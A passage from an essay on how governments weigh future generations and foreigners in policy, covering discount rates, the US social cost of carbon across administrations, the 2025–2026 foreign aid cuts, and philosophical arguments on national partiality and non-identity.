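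But it works only if somebody sets the money aside and nobody touches it for a century. The experiments on pension reform suggest that many voters would not rely on that happening. A fund also can't compensate someone the waste has already killed.

OMB added the 3 percent rate because regulations often take money that people would have spent rather than invested. John Graham describes the rate as the after-tax return on savings, which shows how much interest people want in exchange for waiting to spend their money.

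Expected growth is another reason to discount. Economists often write the rate as

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*,

where *δ* is pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Suppose incomes grow by 2 percent a year. People in 100 years will be 7.2 times as rich as people today, and an extra dollar will do them about a seventh as much good. The discount rate is then 2 percent even if *δ* is zero and every future person's welfare counts in full. So the 2023 rate was compatible with equal concern for every generation, although OMB arrived at it from the return on government bonds rather than from this formula.

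The best-known dispute about these numbers is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler 2025) reports that Stern set *δ* at 0.1 percent and *η* at 1, while Nordhaus preferred 1.5 percent and 2. With growth of 1.5 percent, Stern's discount rate is 1.6 percent and Nordhaus's is 4.5 percent. The $1 million of damage in 100 years is then worth about $204,000 today at Stern's rate and $12,000 at Nordhaus's, a factor of 17. The difference in *δ* accounts for a factor of only 4. The rest comes from Nordhaus's higher *η*, which gives more weight to the fact that later people will be richer.

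Taking the discount rate from the market doesn't avoid the moral question of whether a government may have any pure time preference. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, objected that interest rates don't reflect the preferences of young children or future generations, and that OMB's decision to exclude them was arbitrary. This is a good objection, because when an agency takes its rate from the savings market, living savers decide how much weight future people's losses get.

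OMB seems to have been uneasy about this too. The 2003 circular was its first guidance to treat effects on later generations as a separate problem. Agencies still had to show results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, but OMB also told them to discuss the ethics and let them add results at a lower rate above zero.

### Rates that fall over time

The economist Martin Weitzman developed a technical argument for using lower rates over long periods, based on the fact that nobody knows what interest rates will be in the distant future. Suppose the right rate for the whole period is equally likely to be 2 percent or 7 percent. The expected present value of $1 million in 100 years is then the average of $138,000 and $1,150, or about $70,000, the same as it would be with a known rate of 2.7 percent. The equivalent rate is 4.2 percent over 10 years and 2.2 percent over 300 years. It falls towards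 2 percent because the 7 percent possibility adds less to the average as the period gets longer.

When Weitzman surveyed 2,160 economists, the vast majority said they would use lower discount rates for long-term projects. The British Treasury does this in the Green Book, its guidance for all government departments. In the 2022 edition, the rate is 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent up to year 75 and 2.5 percent up to year 125. It keeps falling in steps to 1 percent after year 300.

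For damage 100 years away, the British rates give almost the same present value as a constant 3 percent rate. For damage 300 years away, they give ten times the present value that a constant 3 percent does, but only about half of what a constant 2 percent does. Britain's approach therefore gives the distant future more weight than the 2003 American rules did, but less than the 2023 ones.

The Treasury divides its initial 3.5 percent rate into 2 points for growth, 1 point for the risk that some catastrophe will wipe out the benefits, and half a point for pure time preference. Only pure time preference gives later people less weight. If it applied unchanged for a century, it would reduce the weight of a person's welfare to about 61 percent of what it would be today. The rate for effects on health and life starts at 1.5 percent, because a year of healthy life doesn't become less valuable to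 people as they get richer. For very long-term and irreversible effects on later generations, analysts also have to show the result without pure time preference. So the British government does officially discount the welfare of future people, but by much less than its main rate suggests.

### Who has standing: the social cost of carbon

American presidents have repeatedly changed the rules on standing for one pollutant, which makes it possible to see how much depends on them.

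The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Analysts add a tonne to a model of the climate and the economy and estimate the extra damage in every later year, such as lost crops, flooding and deaths from heat. They then discount the damage and add it up. If *D* is the damage in country *i* in year *t*, the social cost of carbon is

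SCC = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × Σₜ *D*ᵢₜ / (1 + *r*)^*t*,

where *s* is 1 for a country whose people have standing and 0 for any other.

Federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The agencies used different figures until 2010, when an interagency working group under President Obama gave them a common set based on damage to the whole world. This broke sharply with past practice. The 2003 circular had told agencies to focus on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report any foreign effects separately. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, found only one earlier American analysis that had counted foreigners, a 1980 study of uranium milling that included harm to the health of Canadians and Mexicans.

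The working group's figures were $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide at a discount rate of 5 percent, $21 at 3 percent and $35 at 2.5 percent, in 2007 dollars. A fourth figure, $65, allowed for unusually severe damage. The group also made two rough estimates of the American share of global damage: 7 to 10 percent, from one of its models, and 23 percent, based on America's share of world output. Applying these shares to the 2010 figures separates the effect of counting foreigners from the effect of the discount rate.

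| Whose damage counts | 5 percent | 3 percent | 2.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $5 | $21 | $35 |
| Americans' only, at 23 percent of the total | $1.15 | $4.80 | $8.05 |
| Americans' only, at 7 to 10 percent of the total | $0.35–0.50 | $1.50–2.10 | $2.45–3.50 |

Halving the discount rate from 5 to 2.5 percent multiplies the value by 7. Counting foreigners multiplies it by 4 to 14, so whether to count them matters about as much as which discount rate to use.

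In 2017 the first Trump administration disbanded the working group. Agencies went back to counting only domestic damage and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) reports that these changes cut the official estimate from $43 to $3–5. The paper gives these amounts per tonne of carbon, but the official American figures are per tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $43 per tonne of carbon would be less than $12 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

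In its analyses from those years, EPA estimated the domestic figure at about $7 at a 3 percent discount rate and $1 at 7 percent, with small differences by year of emission and price level. Leaving out foreigners therefore cut the value to roughly a sixth, and raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent cut what remained to about a seventh.

President Biden restored the working group in 2021, and it set an interim global figure of $51 at a 3 percent discount rate. In 2023 EPA used newer climate models to produce a global estimate of $190 at 2 percent. EPA's estimate was $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent, so lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled the value. For its 2024 limits on power plant emissions, EPA used about $220 in 2019 dollars, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that doubts the figure is accurate.

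### The position since 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. Jeffrey Clark, then OMB's acting head of regulation, followed with *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (2025). Clark told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. They should leave out effects abroad unless the law says otherwise. Even where a court requires them to estimate emissions, they should not put a money value on the damage. Clark expected the cases requiring a money value to be "few to none". Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the memo revoked the $190 figure.

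Clark's main argument was that the estimates are too uncertain. The memo lists doubts about whether emissions are changing the climate at all, how fast economies and populations will grow, and which discount rate is right. Some of these uncertainties are real, as the range from $1 to $340 shows. But leaving the damage out has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is lower than any official estimate. Damage to living Americans gets no money value either, so this isn't a return to counting only Americans. None of the five standards would justify it unless the expected damage were negligible.

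The administration went further in February 2026, when EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public. EPA (2026) concluded that it has no authority to set emission standards for new vehicles in response to global climate change. In September it repealed most of the 2024 carbon limits for power plants, effective 16 November. That repeal relies largely on technical and cost arguments, according to The National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). EPA has also proposed a wider repeal that would remove the remaining limits and the findings behind them.

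GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review for Congress, reports EPA's estimate that the September repeal will save $160 billion at a discount rate of 3 percent. In 2024 EPA expected the limits to prevent about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2047. That much carbon dioxide does about $300 billion of damage at $220 a tonne, or about $10 billion at $7 a tonne. The comparison is rough because some of the limits survive and the estimates use different rates and price levels. Still, on climate grounds alone, the repeal seems worthwhile if harm to foreigners is ignored but not if it is counted.

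### Should American rules count damage abroad?

Gayer and Viscusi give the fullest case for counting only domestic damage. They start from the premise that cost-benefit analysis normally covers the jurisdiction that pays. When an American state decides whether to clean up a river, its analysts count the benefits to its own residents and ignore people downstream in the next state. The federal government can correct this by paying part of the cost, which gives the state a reason to clean up more. No world government pays the United States to cut its emissions, so Gayer and Viscusi see no reason for American analysts to include the benefits to people in other countries.

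Gayer and Viscusi also argue that American law supports their view. The Clean Air Act aims to protect "the Nation's air resources". After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, researchers estimated the losses to Americans and did not ask whether Canadians or Japanese people minded the spill too. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA did not have to consider how its asbestos ban would affect a Canadian mining company. They accept that none of this forbids a global figure, but it does make using one for carbon look like an exception.

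The exception can change the verdict on a policy. EPA's proposed 2014 limits on power plants would have brought $30 billion of climate benefits in 2030 and cost $7.3 billion. Gayer and Viscusi calculate that only $2.1–6.9 billion of those benefits would have gone to Americans, which is less than the cost. The limits would still have passed the cost-benefit test because they also reduced other air pollution. For the fuel economy standards that EPA proposed for cars in 2011, climate benefits made up only about a tenth of total benefits even at the global value, so counting foreigners hardly affected the result.

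The most practical reply is that other countries may reciprocate. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes climate policy as a prisoner's dilemma. Every country would be better off if all used the global figure, but each does better still by using its domestic figure while the others cut their emissions. If countries deal with one another repeatedly and care enough about the future, they may cooperate. Using the global figure could then be in America's interest, because it would lead China and others to make cuts that benefit Americans.

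Gayer and Viscusi accept that reciprocity could justify counting more than the domestic benefit, but doubt that it justifies the full global figure. For that, American cuts would have to prompt enough foreign cuts to give Americans 4.4 to 14.3 times the benefit they get from the American cuts alone. The United States produces about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so if every other country cut its emissions in the same proportion, each tonne cut in America would lead to about seven tonnes of cuts abroad. Americans would then get about eight times that benefit, which is within the range, so complete reciprocity could justify a value near the global figure. But complete reciprocity is unlikely, and some countries might do less if America did more. Reciprocity therefore supports a value well above the domestic one, though probably below the global one.

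A second reply is that Americans care about what happens to people elsewhere. Gayer and Viscusi agree that this should count, but only as a preference of Americans. Because people spend far more on themselves than they give to charity, Gayer and Viscusi expect this preference to add a fraction of the foreign damage. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $190 of damage, $19 of it to Americans, and Americans together would pay 5 cents to spare foreigners a dollar of loss. Avoiding that tonne would then be worth about $28 to Americans. The real fraction is unknown, and Gayer and Viscusi call for research to measure it.

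The article in Resources applies the same reasoning to grandchildren, since living people's concern for them is also a kind of altruism. Gayer and Viscusi themselves compare Stern's nearly equal treatment of later generations with Obama's equal treatment of foreigners, and argue that both neglect "the domestic benefits to current citizens". Taken to its conclusion, their argument leads to the preference-inclusive standard restricted to Americans, under which future Americans matter only as far as living ones care about them. The official estimates have instead always counted future Americans' losses directly. A government that counts those losses but leaves out foreigners because they don't pay needs another reason for the difference, since people in 2200 don't pay for today's regulations either.

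Damage abroad can also harm the United States. Drought there may drive people to migrate, disrupt trade or destabilise governments, and the rough domestic estimates leave these effects out. Even an agency that cares only about Americans should therefore use a somewhat higher figure, though nobody knows how much higher.

Since 2009, Britain has valued carbon at the cost of meeting its own emissions targets, so analysts do not have to decide who has standing. Politicians made that decision when they set the targets, though they did not have to state it. For sectors covered by European emissions trading, the central value was £4.48 a tonne in 2014, rising to £77.66 in 2030 as the targets became harder to meet.

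### What a life counts for in a poor country

A cost-benefit analysis can give foreigners standing but still give them less weight than citizens. Bressler estimates that emitting 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 5.7 average Americans emit in their lifetimes, will cause one extra death worldwide by 2300. Of these deaths, 83 percent are in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and 2 percent are in the Western Hemisphere. The social cost of carbon therefore depends heavily on how analysts value a death in a poor country.

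Official cost-benefit rules usually start from the value of a statistical life, the sum a population will pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. Poor people can pay less, so the sum is lower in poor countries. In its 2023 estimate, the EPA valued deaths in proportion to average income in the country where they occur. If a country's average income is a fortieth of America's, a death there counts a fortieth as much as an American death.

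Bressler kept the deaths and other damage the same and changed only how the calculation values lives and losses. EPA's method gives a social cost of carbon of $237 per tonne for 2025. American agencies have usually valued rich and poor Americans' lives equally, and doing the same worldwide, by valuing every life at the global average, gives $380. Also accounting for a dollar mattering more to a poor person than to a rich one gives $3,567, which means that a tonne of carbon dioxide reduces human welfare as much as taking $3,567 from an average American would. Giving extra priority to people who are badly off raises the figure to $11,839.

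The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, whereas Bressler finds that moving from Nordhaus's discounting to Stern's multiplies the social cost of carbon by only 4. Bressler concludes that how analysts value lives in rich and poor countries now matters more than any other choice in the calculation. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Bressler knows of no government that uses the fourth method, while several administrations have used discount rates further apart than Stern's and Nordhaus's. Without the fourth method, the factor falls from 50 to 15, but this is still larger than the factor of 7 between EPA's domestic figures at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, so the conclusion probably holds.

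The global figures of 2010 and 2023 therefore gave foreigners less weight than the word "global" suggests. In the formula *s* × *w* × *p* × *N*, a farmer in Niger had an *s* of 1 but a much smaller *w* than an American. In 2023, OMB began allowing agencies to use the third method, but Trump's order to restore the 2003 circular withdrew that permission.

### Which standard the calculations fit

All of the official estimates count people not yet conceived, so they don't follow the living-citizens or existing-people standards. About half of the deaths in Bressler's model happen more than 100 years after the emission that causes them, when almost everyone now alive will be dead on ordinary assumptions about lifespan. Even the domestic figure from Trump's first term included damage to Americans of the 22nd century, although a 7 percent discount rate made it tiny. The National Environmental Policy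 Act of 1970 also supports counting future people, since it refers to the needs of "present and future generations of Americans".

However, the estimates include no value for later people coming to exist. Agarwala and Tol's model, which is similar to Nordhaus's, uses a population scenario fixed in advance, so an extra tonne of carbon dioxide can make people poorer but can't change how many there are. When someone dies of heat in Bressler's model, the social cost of carbon includes the value of that person's life but nothing for the children they might have had.

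A smaller future population lowers the social cost of carbon because fewer people suffer the damage. If everyone now alive became infertile, the official estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide would fall sharply, and no other term in the formula would show a loss.

Stern's discount rate treats extinction in a similar way. According to Gayer and Viscusi, Stern's 0.1 percent a year represents the chance that humanity will die out, which comes to almost 10 percent over a century. The possibility of extinction lowers the present value of later benefits by making them less certain, but the formula doesn't count extinction as a cost in itself. Britain's allowance for catastrophe works in much the same way.

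The expected-population standard recommends this. The 2003 circular applies the standard to the United States, and the 2010 and 2023 estimates apply it to the world, although with unequal weights for rich and poor countries.

Analysts may hold population fixed for convenience, though, rather than on principle. A single regulation has no predictable effect on population size, so the assumption simplifies the model and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Parfit recommended much the same shortcut. So although the rules are strong evidence that officials count future people's losses, they are weak evidence that officials would be indifferent to whether those people ever exist.

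## How far voters and governments count foreigners, and whether they may

Official American climate figures have counted foreigners under some presidents but not others. Foreign aid is a more direct test of how much governments care about people abroad, because taxpayers give something up for them. Under the existing-people standard, a government would spend each dollar wherever it does the most good for anyone now alive. Much of its budget would go to the poorest countries, where a dollar buys more and matters more to the person who gets it. Rich countries actually spent about a quarter of 1 percent of their income on aid in 2025, and they are cutting it further.

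### Aid in 2025 and 2026

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, keeps the standard statistics on foreign aid. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that its 34 donor countries gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income. After inflation, this was 23.1 percent less than in 2024, the largest fall on record. The share had been 0.37 percent in 2023, according to Focus 2030's *Historic drop in Official Development Assistance in 2025* (2026).

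| Donor | Aid in 2025 | Share of national income | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $29.1 billion | about 0.55 percent | −17.4 percent |
| United States | $29.0 billion | about 0.1 percent | −56.9 percent |
| United Kingdom | $17.2 billion | 0.43 percent | −10.8 percent |
| Japan | $16.2 billion | about 0.35 percent | −5.6 percent |
| France | $14.5 billion | 0.42 percent | −10.9 percent |

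The shares for Germany, the United States and Japan are rough calculations based on the size of their economies. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the United Nations target of 0.7 percent, and Norway gave the largest share, at 1.03 percent.

Poor foreigners receive less than these totals suggest. Donors spent about 13 percent of the money on refugees inside their own countries. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including money from European Union institutions, while the world's least developed countries, with more than a billion people, received $28.1 billion between them. Almost half of Ukraine's money came as loans under a single programme, but Ukrainians still got far more per person. Donors clearly consider their own security as well as other people's needs.

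Aid is still falling. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, puts aid at 0.25 percent of national income in 2025 and projects 0.23 percent in 2026 and 0.21 percent by 2028. Donors' incomes are growing, so falling incomes do not explain the cuts. The British government, for example, is reducing aid to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence, according to the Foreign Office's *Statistics on International Development* (2026).

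Health programmes are losing the most. The OECD projects that aid for malaria control could fall by up to 60 percent between 2024 and 2026. Malawi, which relies on foreign money for about 60 percent of its health spending, is likely to lose half of the health aid it gets from individual donor governments.

The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall in aid in 2025, as the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the agency that had run most American aid. Cavalcanti and colleagues (The Lancet, 2025) compared death rates in 133 countries and territories that had received different amounts of USAID money since 2001, and projected that the cuts would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 8 to 20 million. Countries that received more money may also have differed in other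 ways that affected death rates, and other donors might replace some of the lost money.

### What weight do these choices imply?

Economists have tried to estimate how much a government values foreigners from the amount of aid it gives. The best-known attempt is *Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki 2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005.

They began by asking what a government would do if it cared equally about everyone alive. In their model, a single income tax covers the whole world and pays everyone the same basic grant. Even after allowing for high taxes discouraging work, the best tax rate in the model is 62 percent, and the average American would send $16,432 a year abroad. Actual American aid in 1998 was $33 per person.

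One explanation for the gap is that Americans care less about foreigners. Another is that they expect much of the money to be wasted. Kopczuk and colleagues could not separate the two effects, but they calculated how large the effects must be in combination.

Suppose a government is satisfied with the amount of aid it gives. An extra dollar sent abroad must then seem no more valuable to it than a dollar spent at home. If *b* is the weight it gives to a foreigner's welfare, *a* is the share of aid it expects to be wasted, and *M* is the good an extra dollar does for someone who receives it, then

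*b* × (1 − *a*) = *M*(at home) / *M*(abroad).

In the model, a dollar bought about three times as much in India as in the United States. Even after adjusting for this, the average Indian consumed only about a 25th as much as the average American. Under the researchers' main assumptions, a dollar therefore does roughly 290 times as much good in India, which implies a weight of 1/290, or 0.0035. For Ethiopia, then the poorest country in the comparison, the weight is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The average for all foreigners, including those in rich countries, is 0.16.

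Waste alone is a poor explanation for numbers this small. If only 5 percent of the aid to Ethiopia reached the people it was for, the weight on an Ethiopian's welfare would still be just 0.01. Some kinds of aid also lose little in delivery. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports that fees for delivering cash to poor households are typically no more than about 3 percent of the money.

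But the exact weights are not very informative, because they depend heavily on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer (*η* in the discounting formula). Under other assumptions that Kopczuk and colleagues tried, the weight for India ranges from 0.0001 to 0.0235.

A more serious problem is that the weights hardly depend on how much aid the United States gives. The researchers calculated them from a version of the model without aid, because actual aid was too small to make much difference. Five times as much aid would have given almost the same results. A French person gets a weight of 0.82 because France was somewhat poorer than the United States, not because anyone measured American feelings about the French. So the weights mostly measure how good an opportunity to help foreigners the United States is passing up. A government might pass it up out of indifference, but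 it might also doubt the evidence or never have considered the question.

The closure of USAID allows a cruder check that does not depend on *η*. American aid fell by about $38 billion a year. If the estimate of 14 million deaths is right, about 2.3 million people die each year as a result, so the government saves around $16,000 for each life lost. American agencies usually value a statistical life at home at more than $10 million, over 600 times as much. Waste can't explain this gap, because the estimate is based on what aid achieved after any waste. Even if the true death toll is a tenth as large, the ratio is still about 60 to 1.

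This does not prove that officials consciously value a foreigner at a 600th of an American. They may not have believed that so many people would die. Governments also neglect cheap ways to save lives at home, such as preparing for disasters. Still, it is hard to imagine an American government withdrawing a programme that saved American lives for $16,000 each.

### How people divide money between compatriots and foreigners

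Voters seem to favor compatriots much less than their governments do when the voters' own money is not at stake. For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries with 85 percent of the world's population. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between a random stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world. Both strangers had the same standard of living, and respondents could not keep any of the money.

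On average, people gave 37.5 percent of the money to the foreigner and 62.5 percent to the compatriot. If we make the usual assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money (an *η* of 1), the best division is proportional to how much the giver cares about each person. The average split therefore corresponds to giving a foreigner 60 percent (37.5/62.5) of the weight of a compatriot.

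The same people favoured those close to them over other compatriots about as much as they favoured compatriots over foreigners. When they divided money between a stranger in their own country and someone closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or a person of the same religion, they gave the stranger 38.1 percent on average.

Most respondents seem to think the way they divide the money is morally right. Interviewers asked half the respondents what they would do and the other half what would be morally right, and the answers were almost identical. Nobody answered both versions, so the match did not come from people trying to be consistent. VoxEU's *Moral universalism*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that people who divide the money differently mostly disagree about morality, rather than failing to live up to a shared ideal.

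The survey asked about hypothetical money, although in an earlier American experiment, people who split hypothetical money equally tended to do the same with real money. The researchers also reversed the answers of about 7 percent of respondents, who had given more to the more distant person and had probably misunderstood the question. The results barely change without this correction.

The same people were much less generous when asked about their government. Some of them rated, on a four-point scale where 1 is the strongest agreement, the statement that it should focus on helping the poor at home rather than the poor elsewhere. Average answers stayed between about 1.3 and 1.7, even among people who had divided the money most equally. Many people apparently think a government owes more to its citizens than a private person owes to fellow citizens.

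Many people in rich countries still support giving more aid to poor ones. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* includes results from a survey that Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone carried out in early 2026. In nine rich countries, 73.5 percent of respondents supported rich countries giving 0.5 percent of their GDP to the governments of poor ones, about twice what they gave in 2025. Almost 60 percent said they would personally donate 0.5 percent of their income if everyone in rich countries doing so would end extreme poverty. People can support this much aid and also want their government to focus on the poor at home, since their country would keep 99.5 percent of its GDP.

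Voters can say they care about foreigners without acting on it, and they rarely punish governments for cutting aid. This may be partly because they overestimate how much is spent. Polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, have found that Americans on average thought foreign aid took up about a quarter of the federal budget, when the true figure was around 1 percent.

In late 2020, Philip Clarke and colleagues surveyed adults in seven rich countries about sharing COVID-19 vaccines, which people badly wanted for themselves. About half favoured donating some of their country's vaccine to poorer countries. Governments also promised donations, but most of the doses came late. At the end of 2021, rich countries were giving third doses to healthy adults, while fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

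### May a government favour its own citizens?

The philosopher David Miller gives the best-known defence of national partiality, in *On Nationality* and later work. He thinks belonging to a nation is a valuable relationship, somewhat like belonging to a family, and that such relationships come with special duties. Compatriots share a public culture and make sacrifices for one another, and a welfare state would be hard to sustain if they felt no more loyalty to each other than to anyone else. On this view, a government can look after its own poor first without misjudging how much foreigners matter, just as parents can feed their own children first without misjudging how much other children matter.

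Samuel Scheffler has described a problem with special duties. If the members of a rich group form close bonds and so come to owe each other more, poor outsiders have a weaker claim on the group's help than before, although they never agreed to this and gain nothing from the bonds. Poor nations do have valuable bonds of their own, as Miller can reply, but people in Malawi can't buy many malaria drugs for each other, however close their bonds are. Miller also accepts that rich nations have some duty to protect foreigners' basic rights when their own governments cannot, so his theory does not justify ignoring foreigners.

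In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Robert Goodin defends a division of labour between states without assuming that compatriots matter more. He compares states to doctors in a hospital. Every patient matters equally, but each doctor looks after particular patients because all patients would get worse care if every doctor tried to treat everyone. Goodin argues that states are responsible for their own citizens for the same reason.

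This is a good argument for having the Finnish government run Finnish schools, but a much weaker one for neglecting people whose own state can't help them. Similarly, a doctor should not ignore a dying patient because the patient's own doctor hasn't turned up. Goodin accepted this and held that other states share responsibility for such people. Many people are in this position. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that nearly ending extreme poverty through cash payments would cost a simple average of 16 percent of GDP across 34 mostly poor countries, which many of them could not raise on their own. Rich countries could pay for it worldwide with about 0.47 percent of their GDP. Someone could object that foreign money makes governments less answerable to their own people. That is a reason to choose aid carefully, but not to withhold urgent help, such as malaria treatment for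 a child, until government improves.

If citizens have duties to foreigners, their government can carry out those duties for them, even if it is simply their agent. People who distrust both philosophers often argue that a government, as its citizens' agent, should spend their money for their benefit, just as a lawyer works for a client and not for the other side. But an agent's duties depend on what the people it acts for want and owe, and most citizens in the 2026 survey said they would support more aid. The argument does rule out officials giving away money against voters' settled wishes, but it can't show that whatever voters want is permissible.

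In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that people's distance from us doesn't change how much they matter, though it may affect how well we can help them. He imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and said he ought to wade in even though it would ruin his clothes. He argued that we should likewise prevent very bad things elsewhere if we can do so without giving up anything morally important.

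The usual objection to Singer's argument is that it demands too much. Saving one drowning child ruins a pair of shoes, but there is always another child to save, so a person who followed Singer consistently might have to give away most of what they own. Miller adds that a passer-by is the only person who can save the child, while many governments and institutions share responsibility for world poverty. Singer thought it didn't matter how many other people could help if they weren't helping.

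The demandingness objection is stronger for individuals than for governments, because a government can spread the cost over millions of taxpayers. Singer's conclusion also doesn't require equal concern. At $16,000 per life saved, a government that valued each citizen 100 times as much as a foreigner would still have good reason to fund USAID's health programmes. Miller and Goodin give reasons for some partiality, but not for a ratio of 600 to 1.

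### Imposing risks on foreigners

Declining to help foreigners is different from endangering them. A country that doesn't pay for its neighbour's hospitals may be ungenerous, but even most defenders of partiality would condemn a country that poisoned its neighbour's river. Similarly, a lawyer may put a client first but may not injure the other side's witnesses.

International law also distinguishes between harming foreigners and failing to help them. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal made Canada pay damages, and ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. No comparable ruling obliges a rich state to give aid.

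Goodin noticed that states sometimes have to treat foreigners better than citizens. A government may tax its own people, conscript them and take their land for a road, but it may not do these things to people in another country. This makes sense if citizens accept such burdens as part of an arrangement that also benefits them and that foreigners have not joined. It would be odd if citizenship simply made a person count for more.

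Leaving foreigners out of the social cost of carbon is harder to justify than cutting aid, because emissions harm them. The same is true of ignoring the risk to foreigners from any technology that could cause a worldwide catastrophe. About 96 percent of the people an American project of this kind would put at risk live outside the United States. They might also share in its benefits, and countries routinely impose small risks on each other, for example when their aircraft fly over each other's territory. But a government can't justify imposing a large risk on foreigners merely by saying it has no duty to help them.

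Some philosophers conclude that foreigners should also have a say. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. The principle explains why citizens should vote on their own laws, and applying it only within a country's borders seems arbitrary when a dam will flood a village on the other side.

Goodin argued in 2007, though, that the principle, taken literally, would have to include nearly everyone in the world. He pointed out that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, which depends on who takes part, so the principle would have to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Robert Nozick had raised a different objection. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer may affect all of them deeply, but they don't get a vote on whom she marries.

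A common alternative is to give a say only to people who must obey the resulting laws. This avoids Nozick's problem but leaves out the villagers below the dam, who may lose their homes without being subject to any foreign law. It seems more practical to count their losses and compensate them, or to require their government's consent when the danger is serious. A government can consider foreigners' interests without letting them vote in its elections. The principle raises further problems for the unborn, who cannot vote.

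### Is the neglect of foreigners a separate issue?

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's critic called governments' neglect of foreigners "an orthogonal moral issue". That is right about future compatriots, since a government can count them without counting foreigners. The domestic carbon figures from Trump's first term, for example, counted later generations of Americans but no foreigners. Miller's theory could even support this approach, since many people think of a nation as a community that includes later generations.

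But Bostrom is right that governments don't apply the standard in his paper. No government that counted everyone now alive equally would spend only 0.1 percent of national income on aid, or cut malaria programmes that save a life for every few thousand dollars spent. The living-citizens standard comes closer but isn't exact. Some aid serves the donor's interests, for example by containing epidemics or supporting an ally at war, but it is hard to explain all of Norway's 1.03 percent this way. Governments appear to give living foreigners some weight, but much less than they give citizens.

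## Whether a democratic government may count future people for less

A government that neglects foreigners can point out that they have governments of their own. The people who will live in its territory in 2300 have no other government to look after them now, so the government needs a different reason to count them for less. It might argue that nobody loses by never being born, that our ties to descendants weaken with each generation, or that a democracy answers to the people who elect it. These are reasons not to demand unlimited sacrifice from living people, but they don't justify seriously harming later people for a modest benefit now.

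### Does anyone lose by never being born?

Narveson's slogan about making people happy summarises his argument in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that whenever we have a duty, we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake. If a couple don't have a child who would have been happy, they have let nobody down. He compared this to promising, where we have a duty to keep our promises but no duty to make as many as we can.

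He also imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the Fervians will soon be much happier because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining them. Average happiness will rise, but no existing Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thought people who count a new child's happiness as a gain make the same mistake, because the child wasn't less happy before it was born.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Martians would have been just as happy outside Fervia. The king's plan therefore creates no happiness, whereas the birth of a happy child does. Someone who accepts the impersonal standard need only claim that the world now contains more that is good, not that the child gained anything by being born. Narveson answered that preferring a larger happy population is a matter of taste. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who had that preference, admitted that he didn't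 know how to argue with people who didn't share it.

Even if Narveson is right, his argument doesn't allow a government to ignore future people, because he also thought it wrong to have a child who would be miserable. If the couple have such a child, they inflict misery on someone, which they would avoid by not having the child. A duty not to inflict misery can therefore count against creating a person, while a duty to make people happy never counts in favour of it.

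The same reasoning applies to the buried waste. When it poisons people in 300 years, there will be people whom the government has made to suffer. A defender of the government could cite the non-identity problem and say that the victims are no worse off, since they would not have existed under a different policy. But the miserable child would not have existed otherwise either, and Narveson still blames the parents, so he can't make blame depend on the victims being worse off than they would otherwise have been.

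The one reply open to a government is that it must avoid creating only lives that are bad as a whole, like that of Narveson's child. Parfit's victims have lives worth living despite the catastrophe. But this reply would allow a government to bury waste that blinds people, as long as their lives are still worth living. Few people would accept that, and anyone who rejects it needs something like Parfit's comparison between the people who would live under each policy. A government can use Narveson's argument to excuse doing nothing about a falling birth rate, but not to excuse poisoning the people who are born.

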